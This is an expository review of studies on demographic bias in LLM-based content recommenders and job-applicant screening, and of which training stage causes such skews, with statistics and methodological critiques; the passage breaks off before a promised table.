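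A language model can rank a new post that has no clicks, because it judges the text. The ranking then doesn't depend on past popularity, but it does reflect whatever preferences the model acquired in training. *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2026) tested for such preferences using 10,000 Twitter posts by 1,000 people who had answered a YouGov survey. The survey recorded nine attributes, including age, gender, race and political ideology. Most earlier audits had to guess such attributes from the posts, so they risked labelling people by the same language cues the model uses to rank their posts.

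The researchers sorted the posts by date and divided them into 100 pools of 100. They asked GPT-4o Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to pick the top ten from each pool. They varied two things:

- The objective: a plain request to rank the posts, or a request for posts of general interest or for popular, engaging, informative or controversial ones.
- The context: the text alone, the text with data about the author's account, the text with the post's likes and retweets, all of these together, or all of these plus the author's survey answers.

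Three models, six objectives and five levels of context make 90 conditions, each with the same 100 pools. Skew here is a group's share of the posts the model chose minus its share of the posts it did not choose, in percentage points. This measure differs from the logarithmic skew used for search results, but zero means no difference in both.

When given only the text, the models preferred longer, more negative and more opinionated posts, and above all posts about news and social concerns. Under the plain request, the share of posts about news and social concerns was 27.6 percentage points higher among the chosen posts than among the rest. The next table shows the resulting skews by author, averaged over the objectives.

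| Authors | Share of the 1,000 authors | Skew from text alone, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 65 and over | 18.0% | +3.5 |
| Aged 25–34 | 15.7% | −2.7 |
| Left | 20.4% | +3.8 |
| Centre | 31.3% | −4.9 |
| Centre-right | 17.2% | −2.4 |
| Right | 10.4% | +2.6 |
| Black | 8.6% | −1.6 to −2.7, depending on the model |

A skew of a few percentage points can greatly reduce a small group's share of the chosen posts. If Black authors wrote 8.6% of the posts in the pool, a skew of −2.1 points would cut their share by nearly a quarter. The oldest authors gained 3.5 points, but this raised their share by less than a fifth. Claude and Gemini favoured men, while GPT-4o Mini slightly favoured women.

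Differences in topic partly explain the age skew. News and social concerns made up 48.7% of the posts by authors aged 65 and over, but only 15.3% of those by authors aged 18 to 24. A model that ranks news highly will therefore favour older authors, even if it has no data on age.

Skew varied greatly with the kind of post the models were asked to pick. Averaged across all nine attributes, it was 1.0 to 1.4 points for popular, engaging or generally interesting posts, 2.6 for informative posts and 3.1 for controversial ones. Men had almost no advantage under "popular" but an advantage of 11.5 points under "controversial". GPT-4o Mini favoured women by 7.0 points under "engaging" and men by 7.3 under "controversial", so an audit that used only one of these prompts could have reported a gender bias in either direction.

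### Likes, followers and stated identity

Showing the models likes and retweets generally widened the existing skews. The number of likes explained 0.3% of the variation in which posts the models chose when it was hidden, and 2.3% when it was visible. Mean likes per chosen post rose from 2.8 to 7.8. The chosen authors' mean follower count rose from about 57,000 to 116,000, although a few huge accounts dominate these averages and the median author in the panel had 133 followers. There were exceptions, such as the oldest authors, who lost part of their advantage.

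Likes reflect what earlier rankings showed people. A language model that uses likes to improve a ranking system therefore inherits that system's feedback loop, in addition to its own bias toward certain kinds of text.

Pagan and colleagues attribute only 13% of the total skew, under both "controversial" and "engaging", to telling the models each author's gender, race, age and other survey answers. Withholding those answers would therefore have prevented only a small part of the skew. Under "controversial", they attribute 72% to the text and 15% to account and engagement data. Under "engaging", the figures were 29% and 58%.

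The researchers added the author's identity only after the models had all the other data, and they didn't test models given only the text and the author's identity. Identity might have a larger effect when a model has less other information, and the percentages could change if the information were added in a different order.

### How much the content explains

Pagan and colleagues tested whether the content of posts explains the demographic skews in the models' selections. They used a regression to compare the chosen posts with the others in the same pool, first estimating how strongly each demographic category predicted selection, then adding topic, length, sentiment and other measured features of the text. Before they added these features, 78 combinations of model and category showed statistically significant associations. Adding the features shrank these associations by a median of 32.8%,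 made 25 non-significant and reversed the sign of three.

About two-thirds of a typical association therefore remained. The disadvantage for Black authors stayed significant only for Claude, while the gender differences weakened but persisted for all three models. These remaining associations could come from features the researchers did not measure, such as dialect or humour, or from cues to identity that the models pick up in the text. The models were poor at guessing authors' demographics when asked directly. Claude named the right race 79% of the time, no better than answering "White" every time, and identified only 17% of Black authors as Black. The other two models mostly refused to answer. A model may still use identity cues in ranking even if it guesses wrongly or refuses to answer.

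Some of the groups are too small for firm conclusions. The panel had only 17 Asian authors, and running more trials on their posts does not increase that number, so a preference for Asian authors that looks consistent across three models may come from a handful of lively accounts. The panel was also older and more centrist than Twitter's users as a whole, and newer models have since replaced all three that were tested.

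The study also shows what the models prefer but doesn't identify which training data produced those preferences. A preference for long, serious posts about public affairs could come from pretraining on news and Wikipedia, or from post-training, if the judges rewarded thorough answers. Running the same pools through an open model before and after post-training would help separate the two. The skew doesn't prove that the choices were wrong, because a human editor asked for informative posts might also choose more news, and therefore more posts by older authors.

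### When the prompt describes the user

Besides any bias related to authors, a language model may treat readers differently according to what they say about themselves. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) built a test for this, called FaiRLLM, in *Is ChatGPT Fair for Recommendation?* They asked ChatGPT for 20 songs or films on behalf of a fan of a named singer or director, then repeated the request with a word such as "female" or "African" before "fan". They used 500 singers, 500 directors and eight attributes.

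One measure of similarity between the plain list and the altered list is the Jaccard index, the number of titles in both lists divided by the number of distinct titles across the two. Two lists of 20 that share 13 titles score 13/27, or 0.48. The unfairness score for an attribute is the difference in similarity between the group whose lists stay closest to the plain ones and the group whose lists move furthest away.

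For films, similarity by race ranged from 0.33 to 0.49, or roughly 10 to 13 shared titles. By country, it ranged from 0.38 to 0.57. The gaps were much smaller for music, where the largest, for religion, was less than one title in 20. Among the continents, the lists for African users differed most from the plain list, and misspellings such as "Afrian" did not remove the difference.

FaiRLLM treats closeness to the plain list as an advantage. This is questionable because the plain list is what ChatGPT recommends when given little information about the user, and a different list might suit the user better. Adding almost any word to the prompt also changes the output. In the music test, even the group with the most similar list shared only about 18 of 20 titles with the plain list. Repeating the test with a neutral word, such as "keen", would show how much of the change is unrelated to identity.

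Naming a favourite director also gives the model a strong hint about taste. *Revealing Potential Biases in LLM-Based Recommender Systems in the Cold Start Setting* (Andre, Dyer and colleagues, 2025) removed that hint by testing cold starts, in which a new user has no history. The researchers gave open models a catalogue of 500 films and asked for the best 20 for someone described only as, for example, "a girl". They averaged the results over five runs.

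Given no information about the user, Google's Gemma 3 4B chose 35.0% action films. The share was 40.5% for "a boy" and 14.8% for "a girl", but 32.0% for "a male" and 18.0% for "a female", so the choice of noun mattered as well as the gender. The larger Gemma 3 12B gave an unspecified user 91.3% Western films, close to the 94.0% for "an American" and far from the 22.0% for "a Japanese". This suggests that the model treats an unspecified user as Western, but the catalogue of highly rated films was probably skewed towards Western films too, so the 91.3% should be compared with the catalogue's Western share.

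Model faults unrelated to identity also affect list similarity. Llama 3.2 3B sometimes repeated the same song, which made its lists look more different. Gemma's smallest version struggled to follow the instructions. On music and films, the 4B version changed its lists less than the 1B or 12B version did, so larger models were not reliably less sensitive to identity.

### Service and stereotype

Recommending different items to different groups can serve users well. Andre and colleagues ask whether recommending Italian films to an Italian speaker is personalisation or bias. Most people would call it personalisation, because language affects whether someone can follow a film. Gender has no such practical link to action films, so using it to recommend them relies on a guess about taste that will be wrong for many people.

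Such guesses can be defended when a recommender knows nothing else about a new user, but only if its lists differ by gender no more than real viewing habits do. If girls watch fewer action films, a list that ignores this will suit the average girl less well. Gemma gave "a boy" 2.7 times as many action films as "a girl". Ratings data that record users' gender, such as MovieLens, could show whether viewing habits differ by close to that much.

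*Rethinking Fairness in LLM-Based Recommender Systems* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about all the tests descended from FaiRLLM. A changed list may reflect a legitimate difference in preferences, so the paper describes an alternative, used in a test called CFaiRLLM, that compares how much each group benefits from its recommendations. This is closer to what users care about, but it requires a good estimate of what they like. Estimating this from past clicks brings back the feedback loop. A girl who sees three action films instead of eight has fewer chances to click on one, and the resulting log will look like evidence that girls do not like them.

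A recommender should at least stop guessing from demographics when the user supplies better information. When Andre and colleagues told Gemma 3 12B that the user was an action-film fan, its lists for most groups moved closer to the list for an unspecified user, especially for "a girl". Stereotyping is therefore likely to be worst in a user's first sessions, before the system has learned anything else about them, and an audit that uses only established accounts would miss it.

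The harm a wrong guess can do also matters. A poor film suggestion wastes an evening, and the user can search for something else. The same benchmark also tests college recommendations, where a student may never learn which colleges the model left out.

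## Testing models that rank job applicants

Some employers receive hundreds of applications for one job, and a model's ranking of them can determine who gets an interview. Real applicants differ in education, experience and skills, so a ranking with few women or Black applicants near the top does not prove that the model treated them differently. To isolate the effect of identity, researchers give a model the same application twice and change only the name or the stated gender.

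### The paired-name test

Economists first used this method on human employers. In an experiment published in 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented resumes. Those with names typical of White Americans received 50% more callbacks than those with names typical of Black Americans. In 2022, Kline, Rose and Walters reported a gap of 2.1 percentage points across about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest US companies.

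Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, repeated the experiment with language models in place of employers. They drew 6,007 postings for entry-level US jobs and wrote four pairs of applicants for each. The applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in their names, one typical of Black Americans (Black-coded) and one typical of White Americans (White-coded). The model saw one applicant at a time and answered "yes" or "no" to whether it would offer a phone interview. Removing incomplete data left 24,024 pairs.

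Only pairs with different answers carry information about bias. If the model accepts both applicants or rejects both, the name made no difference. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, gave different answers in 1,396 pairs. It accepted only the applicant with the White-coded name in 953 of them, and only the one with the Black-coded name in 443:

gap = (953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

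Subtracting one group's acceptance rate from the other's gives the same figure, because the pairs with matching answers cancel out.

If names had no effect, each of the 1,396 pairs would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. That many tosses give about 698 heads, with a standard deviation of about 19, so 953 is more than 13 standard deviations too high to be plausible as chance. The usual significance test for such data, McNemar's, uses the same two counts:

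(|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443) ≈ 186

A statistic above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Four pairs that share a posting are not fully independent, so Gao and colleagues also resampled whole postings and got a 95% confidence interval of 1.82 to 2.43 points.

How much a 2-point gap matters depends on how many applicants the model accepts. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 91%. It rejected about 8% of applicants with White-coded names and 10% of those with Black-coded names, so it was about a quarter more likely to reject the second group. An employer using a screening tool would probably accept far fewer applicants, and a stricter cut-off could produce a different gap.

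A model can also be highly sensitive to names even when the gap between groups is near zero. GPT-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, gave different answers when only the name changed in 2,803 pairs, nearly 12% of the total and twice as many as GPT-3.5-turbo. These differences split almost evenly between the groups, 1,382 to 1,421, so neither gained overall. Some of them may be noise, since hosted models do not always repeat an answer exactly, even at settings meant to ensure it. Sending the same application twice, with the same name, would show how often answers change by chance.

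Comparing an applicant's scores under two names cannot show whether either name raised or lowered the score. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) therefore added a copy of each resume with no name. The model Gemini-fast scored an underqualified applicant lower with a name than without one, and this held for male and female names and for Black, Hispanic and White names. Claude-fast scored a well-qualified human resources applicant higher with either a male or a female name than with no name.

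### Ranking resumes with text embeddings

In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested models that rank all the applications together instead of giving a yes or no for each one. They used each job description as a search query and ranked resumes by the cosine similarity between their embeddings and the query's. The three embedding models, E5-mistral-7b-instruct, GritLM-7B and SFR-Embedding-Mistral, were all built from the language model Mistral-7B.

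The test used 554 resumes and 571 job descriptions in nine occupations, including chief executives, engineers and schoolteachers. For the main comparisons, the researchers used 80 first names, 20 each for Black women, Black men, White women and White men. The surname was always Williams, which Black and White Americans are about equally likely to have. For each job description, the researchers selected the top 10% of resumes. They tested whether the groups had equal shares of these selections for each of the 27 combinations of model and occupation.

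| Groups compared | First group favoured | Second group favoured | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White and Black names | 85.1% | 8.6% | 6.3% |
| Male and female names | 51.9% | 11.1% | 37.0% |
| White men and Black men | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Black women and Black men | 66.7% | 14.8% | 18.5% |
| White women and Black women | 48.1% | 25.9% | 26.0% |
| White men and White women | 18.5% | 25.9% | 55.6% |

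The percentages are shares of tests, not of applicants. White names had a statistically significant advantage in 85.1% of the tests, but that advantage could be large or small in each. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) reanalysed the data partly to report how severe the consequences were. The race percentages also don't fit a total of 27 tests, since 8.6% of 27 is 2.3. They probably combine results from several cut-offs.

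The table shows why an audit should test race and gender together. White men had no general advantage over White women, but Black men were at a disadvantage against White men in every test and against Black women in most. A simple bonus for being male therefore cannot explain most of the overall preference for male names.

The result for race depends on how common the names are in web text. In their main tests, Wilson and Caliskan used White names that were about 5.5 times as frequent as the Black names in Dolma, a public text collection, to match the relative sizes of the two populations. When they used White names that were as frequent as the Black names, the result reversed. Black names had the advantage in 51.9% of tests and White names in 22.2%.

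The first comparison is closer to what applicants would face, since White names are more common. The second suggests that much of the White advantage came from those names appearing more often in the models' training data, which would be representation bias. But frequency is hard to isolate. The matched White names included Wilbert and Bennie, which may suggest an older applicant, and the most frequent White female name in the main set was May, whose count probably includes the month. Mistral's training data is also private, so the Dolma counts only approximate how often the names appeared in it.

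Names had a larger effect when resumes contained less information. When resumes contained only a name and an occupation, the share of gender tests with a significant difference rose from 63% to 85.2%, and the increase came entirely from tests that favoured women. An audit that uses very short resumes can therefore give the wrong size and direction of bias for full-length ones.

### Fourteen language models from 2023 to 2026

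Gao and colleagues ran their yes-or-no test on fourteen language models from eight developers. They also tested thirteen of these for gender, with 48,048 pairs per model. The table shows the gaps for eight models, in percentage points. A positive gap means the model favoured White-coded or male names, and a negative gap means it favoured Black-coded or female names. An asterisk marks a gap whose 95% confidence interval excludes zero.

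| Model | Race gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12* | +1.92* |
| Claude 3 Haiku | −0.35 | −5.80* |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.61* | −1.85* |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −3.01* | −0.84* |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | −0.16 | −0.53* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04* | −2.12* |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |
| GLM-5.1 | −1.60* | −0.67* |

GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model that favoured White-coded names and the only one that significantly favoured men. Of the thirteen models released from 2024 on, nine significantly favoured Black-coded names and four had no significant gap. For two of the nine, Gemini-2.5-flash and Grok-4.1-fast, the gap is no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. Ten of the twelve later models tested for gender favoured women. Claude 3 Haiku had the largest gender gap. Because it accepted only about 25% of applicants, this gap made women roughly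 a quarter more likely than men to be accepted.

The evidence that later models do not share GPT-3.5-turbo's preference is strong because it covers models from many developers, but the evidence for a change between generations is weaker because GPT-3.5-turbo is the only model from the earlier generation. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers changed their post-training between 2023 and 2024 in a way that pushed models towards minority and female applicants, but their experiment did not test this. GPT-3.5-turbo had also gone through post-training, so the presence of that stage alone cannot explain the difference.

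Most of the models are also the smaller, cheaper versions in their families, and the researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning in the GPT-5 family. Acceptance rates were unstable. Given the same instructions, GPT-oss-120b accepted 13% of applicants in the race test and 45% in the gender test. The test held age constant within each pair, so it could not detect a preference like the one Stanford (2025) reported in ChatGPT for older men's resumes.

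### When the average hides the bias

The main result of *Automating inequality?* (*PNAS*, November 2026) was that an average gender gap can be close to zero because opposite biases cancel out. The study's design was registered in advance at Bocconi University in Milan, under the title *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination* (2024). All six models in the final study came out after that: GPT 5.4 (OpenAI), Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic), DeepSeek 3.2, Mistral Large 3, Grok 4.1 (xAI) and Llama 3.3 70B (Meta).

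Applicants now use language models to write resumes and employers use them to screen, so the Bocconi study tested both stages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026), the models first wrote 35,280 resumes for 98 occupations, 60 for each pairing of model and occupation, with the applicant's gender assigned at random. The models then scored the resumes and recommended salaries.

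Differences appeared already in the first stage, where women's resumes more often stressed friendliness, helping colleagues and taking on extra duties, which rarely earn anyone a promotion (Antipov, 2026, *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ*). After the researchers removed names, pronouns and other direct references to gender, a classifier trained on the remaining text guessed the gender correctly 81% of the time. The wording of a model-written resume is therefore a strong proxy for gender even after the name is deleted.

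In the second stage, the direction of the bias depended on the occupation. Women scored about 2.7% lower than men in occupations where women hold less than 10% of the jobs, and higher by about the same amount where they hold more than 80%. Across all occupations, the difference almost disappeared. Changing only the stated gender on a resume could change its score, so the wording of the resumes was not the only cause.

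A cut-off can magnify such small differences. Suppose men's scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, and one man in five scores high enough for an interview. If equally qualified women score 2 points lower on average, with the same spread, only about 15% of them score high enough. In the study's simulation of hiring, women in the most male-dominated occupations were 4.8 percentage points less likely than men to pass the first screening.

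The pay recommendations more consistently favored men. When the prompt stated the applicant's gender, the models recommended 1.6% less for women on average, or about $79 on a monthly salary of $5,000. The difference reached about $186 in occupations where the real pay gap is especially wide. When the prompt used names instead of stating gender, five of the six models still recommended less for women in those occupations, while GPT 5.4 recommended more.

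In SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), Carlos Carrasco Farré of Toulouse Business School argues that earlier studies contradicted each other because biases cancel out in the average. He adds that a model can look fair on average without being fair in any single occupation. An auditor who has only the average would approve it. The results come from controlled experiments in English, based on the US labour market, and do not show how many real applicants lost an interview.

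A Mexican study found the same pattern with a different method. Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026) built more than 14,000 artificial CVs in six occupational categories and had a language model score each one. They then switched only the name and reported gender. Women's CVs for jobs such as truck driver scored higher when presented as men's, and men's CVs for nursing and primary teaching scored higher when presented as women's.

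### More job offers, lower pay

The same model can favour women on one question and men on another. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) tested seven older models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three sizes of LLaMA 2, on 120 real resumes. They asked each model separately how qualified the person was from 1 to 10, whether it would hire them, and what annual pay it would offer.

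Across the models, women were 14% more likely to be hired than men with identical resumes, and most models also rated them as more qualified. Yet every model except GPT-4 and Gemini offered women less pay on average. The widest gap in any industry was 11 cents on the dollar, from Mistral in consulting, but over all industries it was under 3 cents. Each model answered each question without access to its other answers, so the lower pay was not a trade-off for the higher hiring rate.

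The researchers indicated gender either with common male and female names or with neutral names followed by pronouns such as "(she/her)". For Mistral and the smallest LLaMA model, the pay differences were about twice as large when pronouns indicated gender. Asking the models for reasons also lowered the chance of being hired by 15% to 40%.

A more recent Harvard and MIT study of 86,000 AI responses also found that the same candidate received different salary advice depending on gender, according to Scripps News' *Interactive* (2026).

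Studies that combine gender and race further complicate the result. An, Huang and colleagues tested several models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, on about 361,000 invented resumes in *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025). According to VoxDev's *AI in hiring*, the leading models favoured women but put Black men at a disadvantage. Using a different kind of model, Wilson and Caliskan also found that Black men fared worst. Gao and colleagues report race gaps for men and women combined, which could hide a disadvantage for Black men if Black women gained enough to offset it.

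### Why the results differ

The studies differ in almost every part of their design, so their results do not form a single trend over time.

| Study | How the model judged | What signalled identity | Result for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Caliskan | Similarity of embeddings | First name | Usually disadvantaged or no difference |
| Gao and colleagues | Yes or no | Full name | Favoured by most models from 2024 on |
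| Bocconi study | Score and salary | Stated gender, or a name | Score depended on occupation, pay mostly lower |
| Gerszberg and colleagues | Yes or no, rating and salary | Name or pronouns | Hired more, rated higher, mostly paid less |

Wilson and Caliskan tested embedding models, whereas the other studies tested assistants that had gone through post-training. This difference fits the idea that web data leads models to favour White and male applicants and post-training counteracts this. However, the studies also used different resumes, names and jobs, and the reversal after matching name frequencies shows that the choice of names alone can change the result.

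GPT-3.5 favoured men in the test by Gao and colleagues, but it may not have done so consistently. Gerszberg and colleagues also tested it, and almost all of their results on hiring and qualification favoured women. OpenAI updated GPT-3.5 several times, so the two tests may have used different versions. Because GPT-3.5 is the only model that represents 2023, the evidence that gender bias has since reversed is weak.

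Test results may also depend on whether the model is asked for a yes-or-no answer or a score. A yes-or-no answer shows only the differences that move an applicant across the model's threshold, while scores also show differences among applicants who would all pass or all fail. *JobFair* (2024) had models score male, female and neutral versions of each resume and found significant gender bias in seven of ten models.

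Some studies avoid thresholds by having the model choose between two applicants. Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, used this design and found that both gender and the order of the CVs affected the choice. Auditors who use it should show each pair in both orders, because otherwise a preference for the first CV can look like a preference for whichever group they listed first.

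Web pages contain a lot of salary data, and women earn less on average, so a model that predicts a typical salary could recommend less for a woman without rating her any lower. Training that discourages discrimination in hiring decisions might not change that prediction. This would explain why models can choose women more often but recommend lower pay for them, though none of these studies tested that explanation.

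The mix of jobs may also explain part of the female advantage in the yes-or-no test. Gao and colleagues selected postings by words such as "assistant", "coordinator", "associate" and "analyst". If women hold most of the jobs with many of those titles, a bias towards the majority gender in each occupation would look like a general preference for women. Wilson and Caliskan's results do not fit that pattern, since one embedding model favoured female names for engineers, only 15% of whom are women. Breaking down the gaps in Gao and colleagues' data by occupation would test the idea for language models. Llama 3.3 70B is a good place to start because the Bocconi study tested it too.

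## Finding which training stage caused the skew

The hiring tests suggest that web data and post-training can bias a model in different directions, but the embedding models and assistants in those tests also differed in size, data and task. To find the cause of a skew, researchers have to change one training stage, keep the others fixed and measure the skew again. There are four main ways to do this.

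| Comparison | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The same model with and without pretrained weights | Whether the later data can produce the skew alone | A model without pretraining is also less accurate, which changes its errors |
| The same design pretrained on different data | Whether the choice of pretraining data matters | Any bias that all the datasets share |
| A base model and its post-trained version | The combined effect of post-training | Which step of post-training was responsible |
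| Fine-tuning data altered on purpose | Whether a pattern in that data causes the skew | Whether pretraining would cause the same skew anyway |

Most of these experiments used classifiers, which assign labels, so they are indirect evidence about rankers. In the closest test on rankers, which compared random and pretrained word embeddings in text search, pretraining slightly increased the male lean.

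### Two sources of the same bias

In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (2022), Steed, Panda and colleagues tested whether bias in a pretrained language model carries over into classifiers built from it. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a 2019 model, on two tasks: guessing people's occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies with the pronouns deleted, and flagging toxic comments among nearly 130,000 from Wikipedia's discussion pages.

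The occupation classifier recognised surgeons 1.3 times as often when the original biography used "he" as when it used "she". The researchers repeated the fine-tuning on a network with random weights, which had learned nothing from web text. The pattern of bias across the 28 occupations barely changed (correlation 0.93). Removing gender from RoBERTa's word embeddings before fine-tuning also made little difference. Even when the researchers subtracted 50 times the estimated gender component, the correlation with the uncorrected version was 0.96.

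The toxicity task shows why these results do not rule out pretraining as a cause of the skew, even though they seem to. In that task, the bias was a tendency to flag harmless comments that mentioned certain groups with words such as "gay". The table shows how closely the bias in each version matched the original pattern.

| | Comments mentioning the groups kept | All mentions removed |
|---|---|---|
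| Pretrained | 1 (the original) | 0.93 |
| Not pretrained | 0.64 | 0.09 |

The pattern disappeared only when the researchers removed both sources. Pretraining and the fine-tuning data could each produce much of it alone, so removing only one will wrongly make that source seem unimportant. The 0.64 may understate the effect of the comments alone, because without pretraining the classifier's accuracy fell from 94.3% to 67.4%.

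In a regression, the fine-tuning data explained more of the bias than the pretrained model did. When the share of "she" biographies in an occupation was 10% higher, the classifier's rate of recognising women in that occupation, relative to men, was 6.5% higher. When the pretrained model's gender association was lower by as much as the embedding correction lowered it for nurses, that relative rate changed by only 0.5%.

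Balancing the number of "he" and "she" biographies in each occupation did not remove the bias from the pretrained model. Steed and colleagues point out that resampling changes the counts but not the wording of the biographies. If female surgeons describe their work differently from male ones, the classifier can still use those differences.

*On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) reported that the benefit of correcting a model before fine-tuning could carry over to the fine-tuned model. It first trained a language model to be less biased on one or more tasks, then fine-tuned it on another task with no further correction. This finding does not contradict the RoBERTa result, because the 2020 method retrained the model, while the 2022 correction only subtracted a component from the word embeddings.

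### How much later data it takes

Wang and Russakovsky measured how many fine-tuning images it takes to replace a pretrained bias in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data* (2023). They trained one image network to tell men from women, so that it would rely heavily on gender, and three control networks to recognise hats, fringes or chubby faces. They then fine-tuned all four on 1,024 celebrity photographs to recognise each of 11 other attributes. They measured bias as the difference between how often a network wrongly reported the attribute for women and for men.

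The gender-trained network ended up more biased than all three controls for only four attributes: earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes. Pretrained bias was more likely to persist when the attribute was strongly linked to one gender in the fine-tuning images, or was harder to see than gender. Fine-tuning on more images removed the difference. The gender-trained and control networks became equally biased at about 512 images for earrings and about 4,096 for bags under the eyes.

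The researchers also altered the fine-tuning data for MoCo, a widely used pretrained image network. When women made up 20% of the people with eye bags in those images, the network's false positive rate for eye bags was 46 percentage points higher for men than for women. Raising women's share to 30% cut the gap to 27 points, with no loss of accuracy. At 40%, the gap was 5 points and accuracy fell slightly. Since the pretrained weights were the same each time, the fine-tuning data must have caused most of the original gap.

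This seems to conflict with the finding that balancing the biographies did not fix RoBERTa. The results probably differ because a photograph either shows eye bags or does not, so changing the gender mix directly weakens gender as a clue, while a biography contains many other clues to gender.

Fine-tuning also reduced representation bias. A network pretrained on ImageNet, whose photographs come mostly from richer countries, was tested on recognising household objects in homes around the world. After fine-tuning on 128 images, 10% of them from such homes, its top five predictions included the correct answer 8.4% of the time, compared with 13.1% for a network pretrained on more geographically varied photographs. Doubling the share of images from such homes, an increase of about 13 pictures, raised the ImageNet network's score to 21.7%. This shows that a little relevant data can make up for a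 lack of varied pretraining, though varied pretraining may still help, since the other network would probably have improved as well.

All these experiments used ResNet50, a small network by current standards, and retrained every layer. Many developers now keep most of a large model fixed, so later training data can change less of it.

### Changing the pretraining data

Cabello, Bugliarello and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Bias and Fairness in Gender-Neutral Pretrained Vision-and-Language Models*, looked for bias transfer in models that process images and text together. They compared two versions of LXMERT that had the same design and settings but different pretraining data. They also gave LXMERT and two other models one more round of pretraining on captions with gendered words replaced by neutral ones, so that "A woman walking her dog" became "A person walking their dog".

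The neutral captions changed the pretrained models. When the researchers hid the gendered words in a caption, LXMERT filled them in with a neutral word about 37% of the time, up from about 20%. After the models were fine-tuned to answer questions about pictures, however, the effect on bias was inconsistent. On one question set, bias fell for a version of ALBEF and rose for BLIP. Cabello and colleagues conclude that bias before fine-tuning and bias after it are independent. Their evidence does not establish this, because most of the results come from single training runs, and repeated runs of the same model can differ considerably.

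The image-search result is more directly relevant to ranking. For captions that mentioned no gender, every model returned about twice as many pictures of men as of women, whether or not it had trained on neutral captions. But the collection had 345 pictures labelled male and 207 labelled female, about 1.7 to 1. Most of the skew therefore came from the available pictures, and no change to the model's training could fix that.

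*From Global to Local* compared many more pretrained models. It measured bias in 29 versions of CLIP, then chose ten with similar accuracy but different levels of bias. The researchers connected each one to the same language model, Phi-3, to answer questions about pictures and write captions. They trained only a small network between CLIP and Phi-3, using the same data each time.

They then calculated 28 correlations between bias before and after this adaptation, using different measures, tasks and demographic attributes. None was statistically significant, and the strongest was 0.61 (p = 0.06). Adaptation also made the models more alike, raising the average similarity between their embedding spaces from 0.940 to 0.994. They give this as the reason that differences in bias disappeared.

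The convergence is clear, but the lack of significant correlations does not rule out transfer. With only ten models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant, so the study could easily miss a moderate relationship. The starting measurements were also unstable. The model with the fourth-lowest gender bias overall had the highest gender bias on pictures with guitars.

Correlations across models also cannot detect a bias that all the models share equally. If all ten models learned from web captions to associate nurses with women, and all ten kept that association after adaptation, the correlation could still be zero. Comparing the adapted models with one whose image network was never trained on web data would help detect a shared bias.

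### When pretrained bias survives

Pretrained bias may matter most in zero-shot use and least when later training is extensive and has its own bias, which would reconcile these results. The correlation of 0.83 between bias in CLIP's embeddings and bias in its zero-shot search results fits this explanation, as does the rapid loss of pretrained bias in the celebrity photographs.

A language model's bias can also carry over when the model is prompted rather than retrained. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two occupations, or clearly referred to one. For each of 40 occupations, it measured how much more often a model chose that occupation when the pronoun was "he" than when it was "she". Results based on the model's raw word probabilities and results from a multiple-choice prompt had a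 correlation of at least 0.94. A high correlation is unsurprising for two measurements of the same model, but it was not inevitable, since a similar test on nationality found one as low as 0.42.

Post-training does not explain most of the skew in the two models that Sivakumar and colleagues tested. They compared the base versions of Mistral 7B and Falcon 40B with the instruction-tuned versions, which had learned from examples of instructions and good answers. Across occupations, the correlation between the base and tuned models' biases was 0.99 for Mistral and 0.98 for Falcon, so extensive later training had left the pattern almost intact. The average size of the bias fell from 40.9 to 34.1 percentage points for Mistral and from 30.9 to 29.5 for Falcon.

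A better explanation is that later training overwrites a pretrained bias only if enough of the later data concerns the same association. The image network learned what earrings look like directly from a few hundred pictures labelled for earrings. RoBERTa learned nothing new about the groups from Wikipedia comments with every mention of them removed, and it kept its old bias. Most instruction examples probably have little to do with whether "she" can refer to a carpenter. This explanation comes from comparing separate experiments, and no one has tested it by varying the share of relevant examples in the later data while keeping the total fixed.

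### Post-training as a source of bias

Like the R² values for image models, a high correlation between a base model and its post-trained version can hide a shift that affects all occupations similarly. Suppose women are 90% of the nurses, 40% of the doctors and 5% of the plumbers in a base model's stories, and 95%, 60% and 15% after post-training. The correlation is 0.98, even though the share of women rose in all three occupations.

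*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) found that post-training made models choose women more often across occupations when a prompt didn't specify a person's gender, but the base model's occupational stereotypes persisted. This could help explain the mixed results in hiring, where an assistant may favour women on average but score them lower in jobs done mostly by men.

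Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions*, compared base and post-trained models. Each model chose one applicant from each of 70,800 pairs of invented applicants, covering 177 US occupations. The resumes stated gender, race and whether the applicant had a disability. The table gives each attribute's effect on the odds of being chosen, calculated from the changes the researchers report for ten matched pairs of models.

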